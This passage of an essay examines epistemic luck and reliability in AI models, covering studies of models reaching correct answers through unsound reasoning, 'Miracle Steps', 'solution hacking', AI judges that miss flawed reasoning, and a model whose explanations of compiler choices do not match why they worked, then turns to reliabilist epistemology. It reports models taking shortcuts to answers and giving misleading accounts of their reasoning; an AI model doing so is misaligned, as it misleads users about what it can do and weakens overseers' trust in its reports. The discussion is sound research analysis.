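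Memory usually counts as a source of knowledge, so someone who remembers from a book that 19,997 is prime knows that it is, even if they couldn't test any other number. But such a person can normally tell remembering from guessing. A model may print the same confident working whether or not it has memorized the answer, and then the user can't tell the difference. In that case the answer can be safe while the user's belief is lucky, because the user would have believed the model's answer about 19,999 just as readily. The bad arithmetic makes this worse because it looks like evidence that the model can test other numbers too.

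### Correct answers after Miracle Steps

Mang and colleagues tried to find out how often models reach correct answers through unsound reasoning, and why. They began with Qwen3-4B, a small open model they had trained with a reward that depended only on the final answer. They collected four solutions to each of 170 competition and textbook problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways a bad derivation had led to a right answer. Four people with training in advanced mathematics then reviewed the solutions and revised the list.

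| Type | What happens in the solution | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | It uses a step without checking that the step is allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | It tests a few cases and declares a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | The correct expression appears after invalid or unconnected steps | 21 |
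| Unverified assumptions | It assumes something unproven that turns out to hold, such as that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | It makes a mistake that doesn't affect what the question asked for | 15 |

One solution can belong to several types. In an example from Mang and colleagues, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfied an equation. It tried two pairs, which failed, and then wrote down the correct pair with no derivation (a Miracle Step). It checked that pair only for n = 1 and then presented it as the only one (an inductive overgeneralization).

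The types of flaw also differ in how much luck they involve. A correct answer reached by numerical coincidence is lucky almost by definition. But good mathematicians often divide by x without saying that it isn't zero, and this habit may seldom lead them to a wrong answer. The table therefore counts flaws in written solutions, and only some of those flaws made the answer lucky.

To investigate the Miracle Steps, Mang and colleagues made the model give an answer with no working. They used *beam search*, which looks for the most probable outputs, and checked whether the correct answer was among the top 64. It was there for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had produced a Miracle Step and 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound reasoning.

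Mang and colleagues think memory of the training data is probably part of the explanation, and they consider several others. The model usually failed the competition questions even when it could write out its reasoning, so the problems weren't easy. The answers were also hard to guess. In one of the competitions, any whole number from 0 to 999 is possible, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The model might also have used cues in the question to narrow the range, but the researchers doubt that this explains everything, because the success rate was similar for problems whose answers were formulas or functions.

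This suggests that the model remembered the answers but doesn't show it, and the paper describes the link as only a correlation. The table has just 21 Miracle Steps. If the probe covered those problems, the difference between 83% and 63% is about four problems. An answer's presence among 64 candidates is also weak evidence of memory. For one problem the correct answer was 809, and the candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like a rough estimate than a remembered number.

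### How often it happens in stronger models

Mang and colleagues then gave four leading models of 2025 one attempt at each of 32 hard questions, and people graded the reasoning. The share of correct answers reached through unsound reasoning was 14% for GPT-5 (4 of 29), 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (8 of 27), 42% for Claude Sonnet 4 (11 of 26) and 48% for o4-mini (12 of 25).

These rates depend heavily on how the questions were chosen. Mang and colleagues kept a question only if the small model got it right at least once in 32 attempts and used unsound reasoning every time it did. A weak model could therefore get these questions right without a valid argument, and the rates on ordinary questions are probably much lower. The samples are also small, and 4 out of 29 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 30%. o4-mini tended to leave steps out, which made its reasoning hard to grade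 and may have raised its rate. Still, the test shows that stronger models can make the same kinds of mistake. On a geometry question about two rectangles, all four overlooked that the points on a line could come in a different order.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure for newer models on one kind of question. The paper examines solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Of 154 correct answers, 24 came with an error in the reasoning. In eight of these, the model repaired the error or had made it while exploring an idea. In seven, the error concerned a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that didn't affect the result. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two solutions.

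One of those two questions asked whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model argued that an *amplitude* goes down and answered "down", which was correct because the extra mass also lowers the frequency. The other question asked how many values in a certain series lie below 14. The model wrongly inferred that the values above zero come in identical pairs, and it counted one pair. The two values are actually different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. If the question had asked about values below 11.8, counting in pairs would have given the wrong number.

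Two lucky answers out of 154 is a much lower rate than 4 out of 29, but the studies used different subjects and different rules. Yeadon and colleagues didn't count a missing proof as an error if the claim was plausible and true, and many of the flaws in Mang and colleagues' table wouldn't count under that rule. Errors in hard physics are also difficult to find. Their human and AI reviewers agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24.

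Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, report much higher rates for what they call *solution hacking*, where a model reaches the correct answer by search, guesswork or another shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. On hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, a panel of AI judges found solution hacking in 8.2% of correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0% from GPT-5.5 and 44.1% from the older GPT-4.1. Across all solutions, right or wrong, the rate was 2.2% on easy problems and 37.4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

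A model can take a shortcut without relying on luck. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the number's sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The researchers count this as a hack because the problem called for a number-theoretic derivation. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so once the product matched, the answer couldn't be wrong. Another model wrote that it would "bet on a small solution I missed", which sounds much more like luck.

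The judges also made mistakes. On solutions that experts had labelled, they missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their hack rates as lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. But more than a third of the solutions in that sample were hacks. Where hacks are rarer, the same error rates would produce more false alarms than misses, so the low hack rates for the best models may be overestimates.

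*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found the opposite problem. In its experiments, three AI judges assessed 720 solutions and altered copies of them. When an alteration spoiled the reasoning but left the final answer correct, the judges accepted nearly as many altered copies as originals. When an alteration changed only the final number, one judge's acceptance rate fell to 18%. Judges like these would miss most of the lucky answers a researcher wanted to count.

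### Rewarding the reasoning

Mang and colleagues also trained a version of their small model with a reward for its reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each training problem, and a second small model learned to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, they measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts was correct and judged sound by Gemini. The figure was 26.7% with the reward for final answers and 62.6% with the reward for reasoning.

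Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Mistakes that didn't affect the outcome rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to the new model's longer solutions. If they are right, sound arguments with harmless mistakes replaced some of the lucky answers.

The human grading shows a smaller improvement. In the sample people checked, 152 of the original model's 403 correct answers had unsound reasoning (38%), compared with 153 of the new model's 457 (33%). The larger drop in Miracle Steps comes from a count that excluded solutions Gemini scored as perfect, so it covers only the flaws that this kind of marking could detect. Gemini was also stricter than the human graders, rejecting 93 of the 555 solutions they considered sound.

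### Correct actions with incorrect explanations

Outside mathematics, *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested whether models can explain their own successes. Claude Opus 4.5 had to make programs run faster by choosing among 12 adjustments to the *compiler*, the software that translates a program into instructions for the processor. Before each choice, it saw a few measurements from the processor and stated what it expected to improve. The program ran faster after 72% of its choices, but the measurements matched only 41% of its explanations.

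In one case the model recommended *vectorization*, which makes the processor handle several numbers at once, and said this would reduce cache misses (occasions when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory). The program got faster by at most 1.3%, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed from 22.17%. Chacón Sartori infers that the success was epistemic luck. In Sosa's terms, the recommendation was accurate but not apt, because the reason the model gave had nothing to do with why vectorization worked.

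Chacón Sartori connects this to what philosophers call the *basing relation*. A person knows something only if they believe it *because of* their good reasons. A student who has a sound explanation but ignores it and guesses the right answer doesn't know the answer. According to Chacón Sartori, the model's actions and explanations lack this connection. When the task was to adjust the settings for training a neural network, the pattern reversed, and 90% of the explanations matched the measurements but only 60% of the actions helped.

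A model's bad explanation doesn't show that its correct answer was lucky, because the explanation may not describe how the model chose the answer. Yeadon and colleagues note that a written chain of thought need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. People, too, often succeed for reasons other than the ones they give. Many cooks wrongly believe that searing meat seals in the juices, but their success isn't luck, because searing improves the flavour and makes their steaks reliably good.

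Chacón Sartori's own account of the compiler results supports this objection. It suggests that the model chose well because its training text contained decades of practical advice about compilers, much of it sound. If so, the same habits would probably have worked on similar programs, and the successes were fairly safe. Chacón Sartori contrasts the model with a craftsman who does the right thing but can't say why and offers no explanation. The model gives a fluent explanation that may mislead people about what it can do. That is a good reason to distrust the explanation, but it doesn't show that the choice was lucky.

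A better test of luck would check whether the model's choices keep working on slightly different programs and do better than random adjustments. The measurements are also a rough guide to whether the explanations are correct, since a correct explanation can fail to show up in them and a wrong one can match by coincidence. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty at 10 to 15 percentage points.

The same caution applies to Miracle Steps. A model may work something out without writing it down, or write a tidy derivation for an answer it remembered. Errors in the written working are stronger evidence of luck when the task is too long to do without writing, such as dividing a 12-digit number by thousands of primes. If those written divisions are wrong, the model must have got its answer some other way, and the question is then how well that method would work on the next number.

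### Inherited correctness and live correction

If the answer came from memory, its correctness may depend on work that other people did long ago. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) calls an output *answerable* to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. The system includes the model and any tools, records or human reviewers in use. Answerability is *derivative* when it comes from past corrections by people that still shape the model through its training. It is *live* when a new mismatch can still reach the system and change its output.

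If a model recalls from a list of primes that 19,997 is prime, its answer has derivative answerability, because mathematicians checked the list. If the list contained a misprint, the model would repeat it, and nothing in the model would reveal the error. A model that can run a program could divide the number by every smaller prime and find the misprint, so its answer also has live answerability.

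A model inherits accuracy from its training text only if the people who corrected that text were trying to get the facts right. Reynolds points out that propagandists also revise carefully, but to make the text more persuasive. A model trained on propaganda inherits the results of that revision without becoming more accurate.

Another of Reynolds's examples is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A laboratory might report this after a calibrated test, or a model might write it because such figures are typical of laboratory reports. Even if both are right, only the laboratory's report would have been different if the sample had contained 5 mg. So the model's sentence is insensitive, in Nozick's sense, and is true only by coincidence.

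Live correction requires a tool whose errors are different enough from the model's own, and a system that acts on the tool's results. Running a primality test doesn't help if the model ignores the output. Reynolds argues that an automatic checker used in training provides live correction only if it is still there when people use the model. Its past corrections may have made the model better at arithmetic, but they can't catch new mistakes. Reynolds predicts that each kind of tool will help mainly with the tasks that need it (searching records for questions about records, measuring instruments for questions about measurements), but has so far tried out the proposed analysis only on simulated data.

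An answer can be safe without live correction if the fact it reports can't change. Whether 19,997 is prime will never change, so an accurate memory of it can't go out of date. But a memory of who leads a country can go out of date. Suppose a model learned the leader's name before an election, has no access to the news, and gives the same name the day after the vote. If the leader won narrowly, the answer is still correct, but it is now as lucky as a correct reading from the stopped clock.

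## What it means to call a trained model reliable

A model that recalls from a list that 19,997 is prime may be nearly always right about numbers on the list but much less reliable about five-digit numbers in general. "Recalling from the list" and "answering a question about a five-digit number" both describe what it did, so we have to specify the process and the set of questions before we can say how reliable it is.

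Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a model's accuracy is the probability that it gives the right answer for an example drawn at random from a particular *distribution*, which specifies what inputs occur and how often. A model can therefore have one accuracy on random 12-digit numbers, another on a test where half the numbers are prime, and a third on the numbers that users type. Statistical guarantees about accuracy no longer hold when people use the model on inputs from a different distribution.

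### The generality problem

The choice of process is harder. Conee and Feldman (1998) describe someone who sees a maple tree near a house and believes that it is there. The belief is plainly justified, and reliabilists want to say it is justified because a reliable process caused it. But only types of process have success rates, and the chain of events from light reaching the eye to the belief belongs to many types. It was a case of seeing, of seeing in daylight, and of recognising a tree by its leaves. Each type has its own success rate, and without a principled way to choose among them, reliabilism doesn't determine whether the belief is justified. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*.

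Bishop argues that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, not only reliabilism. Someone who defends a belief by saying that they reasoned in a dependable way must also say which way of reasoning they used.

Stefan Buijsman, one of the philosophers whom Grote and colleagues discuss, applies the problem to a user who believes whatever a model outputs. Over *all* possible inputs, almost every model is unreliable. Most possible images, for example, are meaningless static, which an image classifier will usually label anyway. Models can also fail on realistic images. In one of Buijsman's examples, a model recognised vehicles perfectly in ordinary positions but got 97% of the possible poses wrong, and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Yet people who use such models on ordinary pictures seem to get justified beliefs from them. If they do, the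 relevant success rate must be measured over a much smaller set of inputs.

The weakest step is the claim that these users are justified. Buijsman supports it by pointing out that models often do well where people use them, and often outperform humans in narrow domains. That shows the models are accurate on those inputs, but someone who thinks justification requires accessible reasons will say accuracy isn't enough. So the argument is best read as advice to people who already accept reliabilism.

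Buijsman argues that the leading solutions to the generality problem don't let us avoid this conclusion by describing the process more narrowly, so that "believing this model about upright vehicles" is reliable even though "believing this model" may be unreliable over all inputs. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, counts two events as the same process if they follow the same detailed procedure and the psychological factors that affect the processing have the same values. The model runs the same program on an upright bus and an overturned one, and the user, who sees only the label, believes it in the same way both times, so both cases belong to one process. Sorting processes by the user's evidence gives the same result, because the only evidence each time is that the model gave that label.

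A more permissive account would let any factor that changes the success rate divide the process. That would separate the two buses, but it would also draw far too many other distinctions. For example, someone who multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them gets the right answer only for 2 × 2. Narrowing the description towards that case raises the success rate until the process is "adding to find 2 × 2", which never fails. Similarly, a system that always answers "prime" is perfectly reliable at classifying primes. If such descriptions are allowed, every correct answer comes from a reliable process.

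### Restricting the range

Buijsman therefore keeps the broad description of the process and restricts which cases count towards its success rate. First, the cases must match the content of the belief, so if the model has answered "prime", the only cases that count are those where it answers "prime" or should have. Second, the inputs must be similar to the actual one. The range of inputs has to be reasonably large, and nobody may choose it by looking at where the model succeeds, which rules out shrinking it to 2 × 2. The model's reliability within the range must also not be an accident. When it isn't, the reason is usually that the model was trained on similar inputs.

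On this proposal, the same program can justify one belief and not another. Buijsman mentions programs that classified people's gender from photographs with about 99% accuracy for white men but as little as 65% for the group they classified least accurately. A user could be justified in believing such a program's output about a white man but not its output about someone from that group.

The restriction on content also works well for some methods of testing primes. Suppose a model divides a 12-digit number by every prime below 100 and answers "prime" if none divides it. It would classify roughly 92% of 12-digit numbers correctly. But only about 31% of the numbers it calls prime are prime, and the rest are composites with larger factors. The relevant success rate for the answer "prime" is therefore 31%, so someone who believes that answer is relying on an unreliable process.

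Changed conditions are a harder test. If a face-recognition program starts to receive photographs of people in surgical masks, its inputs look different. Under the restriction to similar inputs, masked faces then form a separate range, where the program may do badly, and it seems right that its record on uncovered faces no longer counts there.

But sometimes the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same. Grote and colleagues give the example of Covid-19, where the virus mutated and many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value, so patients with the same symptoms had a different chance of having the disease. Models can also cause such changes, as when a financial model influences the market it describes. Comparing inputs won't detect either kind of change, because a model can now be wrong about exactly the input it handled correctly last year. Buijsman notes the problem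 of outdated models but leaves the choice of time frame open. The proposal needs a restriction on time as well, at least for subjects other than arithmetic.

### A high success rate without any ability

The proposal also has trouble with the program that always prints "composite" and so never identifies a prime. According to OEIS's *Number of primes with n digits*, 33,489,857,205 of the 900 billion 12-digit numbers are prime, or about 3.7%, so the program is right about the other 96.3%. Restricting the range by content makes no difference, because the program gives every number the same answer. Its success need not be accidental either, since training that rewarded correct answers about random 12-digit numbers could easily lead a model to answer this way.

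Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, uses a similar case against reliabilism. In a factory, exactly one widget in 1,000 is defective. Smith, an inspector, ignores his detector and stamps every widget "OK" while playing a video game, so he is right 999 times in 1,000. His colleague Jones uses her detector carefully, but small human errors make her wrong about three widgets in 1,000, so Smith has the better success rate. He offers to bet his manager, at even odds, that he is right whenever he and Jones disagree. He would win about three in four of those bets, because defects are so rare that most of the widgets Jones rejects are good.

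Adler thinks Jones can know a widget is OK but Smith can't. Smith would have stamped this widget "OK" even if it had been defective, so his belief is insensitive, like the belief that a lottery ticket has lost.

A reliabilist can reply that, for the belief that a widget is OK, Jones is in fact more reliable than Smith. If Jones's error rate is the same for good and defective widgets, her "OK" verdicts are right about 99.9997% of the time, compared with 99.9% for Smith's. Adler calculates the 99.9997% figure for a third inspector, Brown, who combines the detector's reading with the known rate of defects, but it also applies to Jones's "OK" verdicts.

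That reply explains why Jones does better but not what is wrong with Smith, since a success rate of 99.9% would satisfy almost any threshold a reliabilist might set. Adler also objects to treating Jones's errors as a fixed probability. They come from interference with a method that could get every widget right, whereas Smith's method guarantees one failure in every 1,000. On Adler's diagnosis, Smith lacks an appropriate connection between the cause of his belief and the fact that makes it true, because nothing about the widget in front of him affects what he stamps on it.

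The generality problem also affects Smith's 99.9%. His method has a very high success rate if it is to put things in whatever category nearly all things of their kind belong to, but the rate could be far lower if the method is to go with any majority, however small. Adler grants in a note that Smith would no longer beat Jones overall on the broader description.

### Four success rates

An overall success rate does not distinguish failing to identify primes from mistaking composites for primes. Statisticians separate these errors with four measures, which Palermos (2023) brings into epistemology in *Dimensional Reliabilism*. Let TP be the number of primes that a system labels prime, FP the number of composites it labels prime, TN the number of composites it labels composite, and FN the number of primes it labels composite.

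| Measure | What it tells the user | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How many of the numbers it calls prime are prime | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Negative predictive value | How many of the numbers it calls composite are composite | TN / (TN + FN) |
| Recall | How many of the primes it calls prime | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Specificity | How many of the composites it calls composite | TN / (TN + FP) |

Palermos points out that all four measures fit the reliabilist idea of a process that yields mostly true beliefs, since each compares one kind of true belief with one kind of false belief. They can differ enormously, as the results for random 12-digit numbers show:

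| System | Right overall | Precision | Negative predictive value | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "composite" | 96% | none, as it never says "prime" | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| Says "prime" if the last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 64% | 9% | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Divides by the primes below 100 | 92% | 31% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Recognises 95% of primes and 95% of composites | 95% | 42% | 99.8% | 95% | 95% |

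On random numbers, more than half of the last system's "prime" answers are wrong, even though it would score 95% on every measure on a test where half the numbers were prime. Composites are so common among random numbers that the 5% it calls prime outnumber the primes it finds. Precision and negative predictive value depend on how common primes are, whereas recall and specificity don't. In the running example the system has answered "prime", so the user needs to know its precision. They can't work that out from a score of 95% on a balanced test unless they also know what fraction of the numbers people ask about are prime.

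The 2023 test of GPT-4 used only prime numbers, so it measured only recall, the share of primes that the model identified as prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports results of 97.6% in March and 2.4% in June.

Palermos argues that the measure that matters depends on what someone is trying to know. A collector who wants to buy a genuine Picasso needs high precision but can overlook other genuine ones. If she wants to buy every Picasso, she needs high recall too. A doctor with plenty of a cheap medicine mainly needs recall, to avoid missing infected patients. If the medicine runs short, the doctor also needs precision, to avoid giving it to healthy people.

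How reliable rapid Covid tests were depended on what they were used for. In two studies that Palermos cites, the tests detected only 40% and 71% of infected people without symptoms. A person without symptoms could still largely rely on a negative result, because most people without symptoms weren't infected. But health officials could not rely on the tests to find most of the infected people.

Palermos calls these two aims *know-that* and *know-most*, and argues that high precision and negative predictive value don't guarantee the second. Recall alone doesn't guarantee it either. A device that found 10 of the 11 cats in an area but also labeled 90 other animals as cats would have 91% recall and 10% precision. Palermos accepts that its user may not know most of the cats, and suggests that knowing most of them also requires some precision, though perhaps less than knowing that a particular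 animal is a cat.

The same distinction explains why a poor test of primality can be a useful tool. The last-digit rule has a precision of 9%, which is far too low for a final answer. But it never rejects a 12-digit prime, so someone searching for primes can use it to discard 60% of the numbers before running a slower test. Someone who needs only one prime, and will use the first number the system offers, needs high precision but not high recall.

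### One serious error

All four measures count every error of a given kind equally. The philosopher Paul Humphreys thought this was a mistake. In a 2020 talk, he argued that one egregious error can be enough reason to stop treating an algorithm as reliable, even if its overall success rate hardly changes. He called these *statistically insignificant but serious errors*. If a program that has correctly identified many suspects from photographs then picks out an innocent person, Humphreys would say that investigators should no longer regard it as a basis for knowledge. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) sets out to answer his talk.

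Durán uses the Ariane 5 rocket to illustrate the problem. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds into a 1996 flight because its horizontal velocity was too large for the number format its guidance software used. The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. One failure made little difference to the software's overall record, but nobody could sensibly have kept trusting it in Ariane 5.

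Durán's reply distinguishes errors by their causes. If an error was a random fault, such as a one-off corruption of the data, it was bad luck and the algorithm may still be reliable. To check whether an error was random, people can run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error comes back, it is very unlikely to be random.

For systematic errors, he proposes different responses:

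- If conditions have changed, as when people start wearing masks, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program.
- If people trusted the program for a bad reason, they should adopt a better standard once one is available. Durán's example is a program that claimed to recognise criminals by their faces with about 95% accuracy, although nothing in it reflected any theory of what causes crime.
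- If nobody thought to test for something important, experts and other affected people have to examine the outputs and may overrule the program. NarxCare, which estimates the risk that patients are misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because the prescriptions for her pets were in her name.

The rerun test doesn't suit language models very well, because a single rerun can confirm a systematic error but can't rule one out. Suppose a model makes a certain serious error in one run out of 100. A second run will probably be correct, so the error would look random to the user. But the tendency to make it is a stable property of the model, and if a million people ask the same question, about 10,000 of them will get the error.

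Like Buijsman's restriction to similar inputs, Durán's response to masks keeps the program's good record but limits where it applies. This is a reasonable answer to Humphreys when people can tell where the limits are, but it is less helpful in cases like Ariane 5, where they discover a limit only through the disaster. Durán concedes that his conditions probably don't cover every case, but adds that serious errors are a problem for any account of when to trust an algorithm, not just for reliabilism.

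Humphreys's claim is strongest when an error reveals how a system works. Suppose a model has correctly classified 9,999 numbers as prime or not prime, and then classifies a number ending in 4 as prime. Its success rate barely falls, but no working primality test would make that mistake. Users would have good reason to suspect that the model had been doing something other than testing for primality all along, and that it might get a whole class of numbers wrong. An error that is serious only because it causes great harm doesn't give them the same reason to doubt the other answers, but it does give them a reason to check more carefully wherever a mistake could do that much damage.

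### Consistency and capability

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this definition doesn't yet fit AI *agents*, which carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers and databases. People disagree about what counts as a failure when an agent gets the right result in an unsafe way. The range of tasks is open-ended, and the surrounding software keeps changing. So they measure four aspects of an agent's behaviour instead, using 12 metrics:

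| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data formats and rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
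| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm the violations do |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it.

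Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but reliability improved much less, with the overall score rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models had better-calibrated confidence and broke fewer rules, but they were still inconsistent from one run to the next. On GAIA, they were no better than older models at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents coped well with simulated tool failures, but many did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning.

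These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software, so other kinds of work might show a different pattern. The overall score also depends on debatable choices. It gives consistency, robustness and predictability equal weight, and it leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy. A program that always prints "composite" with 96% confidence would score about 0.99 out of 1 for overall reliability on random 12-digit numbers, because its answer never varies, rewording the question doesn't change it, and its confidence matches its success rate. The scores have to be read alongside accuracy because they can't show by themselves that a system is reliable in the sense of being mostly right.

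A model's reliability needs to be measured separately from its accuracy because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. A model capable enough to always be right would also be perfectly consistent, which could make separate measures unnecessary, but current agents are far from always right on realistic tasks.

Their formula for *outcome consistency* shows how different. If there are T tasks and an agent succeeds in a share pₜ of its runs on task t, its score is

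C = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)².

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Consider two agents that are both right 60% of the time. The *fixed* agent always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40. Its score is

(60 × 1² + 40 × (−1)²) / 100 = 1.

The *variable* agent has a 60% chance of solving each task on each run, so its score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. (With only five runs per task, chance agreement between runs would raise its measured score to about 0.23 on average.)

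Suppose two agents each solve 60% of tasks. The fixed agent solves the same tasks on every run, while the variable agent has a 60% chance of solving any given task on each run. If both have just solved a task, the variable agent's success was lucky in that it had a 40% chance of failing, whereas the fixed agent would have succeeded on any run. Rabanser and colleagues prefer the fixed kind of agent because people can learn which tasks to give it. Until people learn that, a new answer from either agent has the same 60% chance of being right.

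Consistency also rules out only one kind of luck. The fixed agent's 60 successes might come from memory or from a shortcut that happens to work on those tasks, in which case it could fail on a slightly different task.

The variable agent may have the more useful ability. Suppose the tasks are yes-or-no questions and its runs are independent. If a user asks each question 101 times and takes the majority answer, that answer will be right about 98% of the time. The fixed agent would give the same answer all 101 times and still be wrong on about 40 questions in 100. A single correct answer from the variable agent is lucky, but a user who can repeat the question can get a correct answer that isn't due to luck.

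## Whether reliability justifies belief when no one has established it

In version 2 of the prime-number example, the system would score well on accuracy and consistency, but nobody has measured either. A user types in the 12-digit number, reads "prime" and believes it. The belief is true and comes from a reliable source, but the user could not say why anyone should trust that source.

Whether the belief is justified depends partly on a dispute in epistemology between internalists and externalists. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, quotes the philosopher Laurence BonJour's definition of internalism, on which everything that justifies a belief must be "cognitively accessible" to the believer. Externalists reject that requirement. Process reliabilism is an externalist theory, and in its simplest form it counts the user's belief as justified.

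Whether a user is to blame for believing an answer is a separate question from whether the belief is justified. Suppose a fraudster sells someone a system that only guesses, along with a convincing forged report of its test results. The buyer does nothing wrong in believing the system's answers, but a reliabilist will call those beliefs unjustified. Conversely, a user who believes whatever appears on any screen may be careless even when the answer comes from a reliable system.

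### Norman and Truetemp

BonJour's best-known argument against externalism, from 1980, concerns Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance makes him believe that the President is in New York City, though he has no vision of the city. BonJour thought it obvious that this belief is unjustified.

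In Keith Lehrer's 1990 version, a surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a Mr Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and produces accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never looks at a thermometer, and the device also makes him accept the thoughts without reflection. He correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp doesn't know this, because he has no idea whether such thoughts are reliable.

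If Norman's and Truetemp's beliefs are both unjustified, irresponsibility can't be the explanation for both. Norman could have asked himself where his belief came from, but the device keeps Truetemp from reflecting, so it would be harsh to blame him.

BonJour later put the complaint in terms of reasons. According to *Externalism and Conditional Reasons*, he couldn't see how a fact he wasn't consciously aware of could be a reason for him, and he used "being justified" and "having a reason" to mean much the same thing. An externalist can agree that Norman has no reason to offer and still deny that justification requires one. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour's case doesn't seriously challenge externalism because it depends on a questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. *Spectrum Epistemology* looks for a middle position, in which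 Norman's belief has some legitimacy because a reliable process produced it, but isn't justified.

### What externalists reply

Goldman suggested that Norman's belief starts out justified and then loses its justification to a *defeater*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates defeat with Alice, who sees a red vase in good light. A friend tells her, wrongly, that it is a white vase under red lamps. Alice's eyes are as reliable as before, but she is no longer justified in believing that the vase is red. In Goldman's early account, a belief is defeated if the believer had another reliable process available and would have dropped the belief if they had used it. Norman could have reflected on how little reason there is to think that anyone is clairvoyant.

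In version 2, the user's justification therefore depends on what they have heard. Someone who has read an article saying that chatbots often get primes wrong has a defeater, even though this particular system gets them right. If the user then learns that the article was about a model from 2023, the new information seems to cancel the defeater. But critics have pointed out that Goldman's account, which relies on a simple "would have dropped the belief" test, doesn't handle defeaters of defeaters well.

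Other externalists require more than reliability. Peter Graham bases entitlement to a belief on *proper function*. A process has a function because of its history, as hearts have the function of pumping blood. A power of clairvoyance that appeared by accident would have no function. A trained model's skill with primes might have one, since developers reward correct answers to mathematical questions, and training may have preserved the skill because it gave correct answers. Training that rewarded answers people liked would instead have given the skill the function of pleasing them.

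But proper function doesn't seem to be what Truetemp lacks. In *Plantinga's Curious Reply to Lehrer's "Truetemp" Counterexample*, exapologist (2010) suggests strengthening Lehrer's case by giving Truetemp a mechanism that is reliable, works properly and aims at truth. Truetemp would be just as unaware of it. Similarly, if engineers had designed the prime-number system for this purpose and it worked as designed, a user who didn't know this would be no better able to defend the answer.

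Jack Lyons restricts the kind of process instead. He holds that a belief someone doesn't infer from other beliefs is justified only if it comes from a *primal system*, such as vision, which develops through learning and innate constraints and whose workings the person can't introspect. Norman's power sounds more like the result of radioactive waste or a surgeon's tampering, so it probably isn't a primal system. It is unclear whether this rule applies to a user's belief about the prime. If the user reasons "the system is usually right about such things, so the number is prime", the belief is inferred, and reliabilists require the premises of an inference to be justified too. In version 2, nothing supports that premise. A user who believes the output automatically doesn't rely on the premise, so the less thoughtful user's belief may more easily count as justified.

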